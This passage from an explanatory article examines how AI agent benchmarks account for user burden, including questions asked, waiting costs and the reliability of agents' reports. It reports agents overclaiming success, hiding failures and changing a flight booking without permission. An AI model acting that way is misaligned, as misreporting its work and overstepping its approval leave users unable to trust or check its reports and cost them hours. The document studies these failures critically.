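attention efficiency = (score with intermediary − score without) / (100 × average number of requests)

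The table gives the results for ten projects, each involving several agents. Claude Opus 4.8 did the work, and four different models served as the intermediary.

| Intermediary | Points gained | Requests per project | Attention efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.4 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

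DeepSeek was the most efficient but gained less than half as many points as GPT-5.6 Sol. An efficiency ranking favours an intermediary that asks only the most valuable question. A user choosing between the two should compare the additional points with the additional requests. GPT-5.6 Sol made 0.70 more requests per project and gained 15.8 more points, or about 23 points for each additional request. Most people would probably answer one more question for that gain. With only ten projects, however, one or two well-timed questions could change the ranking.

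*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a human intervention rate, the share of all steps that the human takes. In one task, an agent had to rebook a traveller on the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, it kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission. It succeeded when a simulated user answered its questions and approved the change. It also succeeded when the user took the lead, but the conversation needed 50% more turns.

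On research tasks, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 13.3% alone and 66.7% with the user as an equal partner. The pass rate rose only to 70.0% when the user volunteered information without waiting for a question, while the intervention rate doubled from 7% to 14%. Across research and coding, this extra initiative rescued 27 tasks but broke 13 that the equal partnership had solved. (Wu and colleagues also give a rate of 19.9% for the equal partnership on research tasks, so the increase is more informative than the levels.)

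More human work doesn't guarantee a better result. In bargaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, the simulated human took 93.7% of the steps and no task passed.

The user's share of steps is also a poor measure of burden. If a user takes four of 20 steps, the share is 20%. If the agent takes 76 steps instead of 16 to do the same work, the share falls to 5%, although the user does as much as before and waits longer. Wu and colleagues also track the number of human steps, which doesn't have this problem.

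### Needed and needless questions

Counting an agent's questions isn't enough, because some of them save work. Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2025), in *COCORELI*, divide questions into needed ones, which ask for missing information, and needless ones, which ask for something the user has already said. They also count missed questions, where the agent should have asked but didn't. From these they calculate

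precision = needed / (needed + needless)

recall = needed / (needed + missed)

Suppose a caseworker's request for a letter lacks three details. The assistant asks for two of them and asks three questions that the tenant's file already answers. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 67%. The three needless questions might take the caseworker half a minute to answer, while missing the third detail might leave the wrong payment date in the letter. Bhar and colleagues also use a combined score that gives needless and missed questions equal weight, which wouldn't suit this case.

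They define these measures of user burden but don't publish results for them. They do report how systems handled instructions to place parts on a grid when a detail, such as colour or position, was missing. With two parts to place, one system built from several prompts asked for clarification in 98.5% of cases but still made up a location in 78.2%. COCORELI, their own system, can't act until it has the missing details, and it made up none. Evaluators should also check what an agent does after asking, because a question wastes the user's time if the agent goes ahead with a guess.

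### The cost of waiting

An agent can also take up time when the user says nothing. Sun and colleagues calculated the cost of waiting while studying "reasoning effort", a setting that makes a model generate more text before it answers or acts. Their formula is

full cost = model bill + wage × tokens generated / (3600 × tokens per second)

The user's waiting time is valued at the US average wage of $33.54 an hour. On coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve at every setting, the model bill at the highest setting averaged $1.24. Adding about six minutes of waiting, valued at $3.38, brought the cost to $4.62, so user time made up 73% of the total. In the other comparisons of agents and settings, the share ranged from about 58% to 98%.

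Including the user's waiting time can change which option is cheapest. Sun and colleagues tested a policy of starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only if a test failed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, on tasks in a computer terminal, the policy raised the model bill by 8.2% compared with always using the highest setting. But it lowered the full cost, which includes waiting time, by 5.1% because the user waited less.

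The calculation assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works. If she loses only a quarter of that time, user time falls from 73% to about 40% of the total in the GPT-5.6 Sol example. But the formula leaves out queues and the time the agent's tools take to run, and Sun and colleagues note that switching between tasks is itself a burden.

The only user time included in this bill is time spent waiting. An automatic test decided whether each solution worked, so the bill includes nothing for reading the code, testing it or explaining the task. The policy of starting low also depends on such a test. Without one, the user would have to check the cheap attempt herself before deciding whether to pay for another.

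### Tokens and simulated users

Tokens are easy to count but are an uncertain measure of effort. A user might skim 2,000 tokens of background in a minute, then spend half an hour checking whether a 20-token answer is right. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their token-based measure leaves out attention, frustration and the effort of judging correctness. Their main findings held when they changed the weight on the AI's tokens or counted turns instead, but none of these alternatives measures checking done outside the conversation.

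*Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared an agent's effort with people's. Six experienced programmers and a DeepSeek agent each attempted 84 tasks in 15 keyboard-operated programs that run in a text window. The researchers ranked the tasks by effort, once for the people and once for the agent, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order.

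| What the researchers compared | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People's and agent's success rates | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| People's time and agent's reasoning tokens | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| People's and agent's keystrokes | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.88 |

People and the agent had fairly similar overall success rates, at 76.4% and 82.9%, but often failed at different tasks. The agent was more useful for identifying which tasks take the most work. A designer could use it to compare two versions of a menu, but couldn't convert its tokens into a user's minutes, because the correlation applies only to the order of the tasks.

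Navigation keys, such as the arrows, also made up a smaller share of the agent's keystrokes (14.2%) than of people's (42.4%), as did deletions (0.9% against 8.2%). People seem to have explored and corrected themselves more, so tests with an agent may understate the effort people spend when they get lost. The people in this study were operating software, not judging an AI's answers, so the correlations may not hold for the effort of checking answers.

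JarvisBench and HAS-Bench use AI models to simulate users. The simulated user in JarvisBench has a profile containing its preferences and private information, so it can answer a question immediately. A person who hears from an agent after an hour in a meeting first has to remember what she asked for, and may have to look something up. Asking the user to choose between two colours counts as one request, and so does asking her to approve a 20-page contract.

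Simulated users are still useful for comparing many systems under the same conditions, which would be expensive with people. They can show that one agent asks questions twice as often as another. To find out whether its questions are twice as burdensome, researchers would have to watch people answer some of them and record how long they take, including any time lost on the interrupted work.

### False and incomplete reports

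How much a user has to check depends partly on whether she can trust the agent's report. Suppose an agent fails at 15 of 100 tasks. Its pass rate is 85% whether or not it reports those failures accurately. If it reports all 15 and she has good reason to trust its reports, she can go straight to those tasks. If it reports ten and claims success on the other five, she has to check up to 90 tasks to find the five. At ten minutes a task, that takes up to 15 hours, or three hours for each hidden failure.

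An incomplete report can cause similar work. Suppose an agent has to summarize ten files but can't open one, and doesn't mention this in its report. The user may assume the agent read all ten, and would have to compare the summary with every file to discover that it hadn't.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) found that adding hazards such as misleading messages and unclear error reports to agents' tasks raised the share of runs in which the agents overclaimed success from 27.4% to 61.4%.

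An agent's claim to have checked its own work doesn't always mean the user can check less. Sun and colleagues found that agents generally checked their own work more at higher effort settings, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. In one run at the highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the benchmark's test of that requirement, although the run at the lowest setting had passed.

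Evaluators can score progress reports directly. In a separate part of JarvisBench, Chen and Chen had a simulated user ask the intermediary about the agents' progress, and an AI grader compared the answers with what the agents had done. Scores ranged from 82.5 to 96.3 out of 100. A high score suggests that a user could find out how the work is going without opening the log, although a vague answer could still get half marks.

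### How far the charge of neglect holds

Some researchers have taken the user's effort into account. Imai and colleagues build on PARADISE, a 1997 framework that evaluated spoken dialogue systems by combining task success with the costs of dialogue. Neglect of effort is a fairer criticism of the scores that companies put first. GDPval is the clearest example, because it calculates the cost of review but uses the win rate as its main measure.

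A capability score can reasonably leave out the user's effort. A developer who wants to know whether a new model can write a correct program doesn't need to know how long someone takes to read it. Pass rates are also easy to measure repeatedly, whereas measuring effort requires people, whose times vary with experience, language and equipment. If two models produce similar output and differ only in how often it is right, leaving out effort usually won't change their ranking.

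Leaving the user's effort out of a helpfulness score matters more when a company presents the score as evidence of time saved, or when systems differ in how much effort they require from the user, as agents increasingly do. Three agents could have identical pass rates even if one asks five questions before it starts, another works for an hour and returns a long report, and the third delivers a result with no explanation.

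The newer benchmarks count some of this work, mostly the part that leaves a record in the software, such as messages, requests and generated text, though GDPval and the BMW study also put a price on checking. An assistant trained to minimize token cost might give shorter answers with fewer sources. The benchmark would then record a lower cost, but users who wanted to check the answers would have to find the sources themselves.
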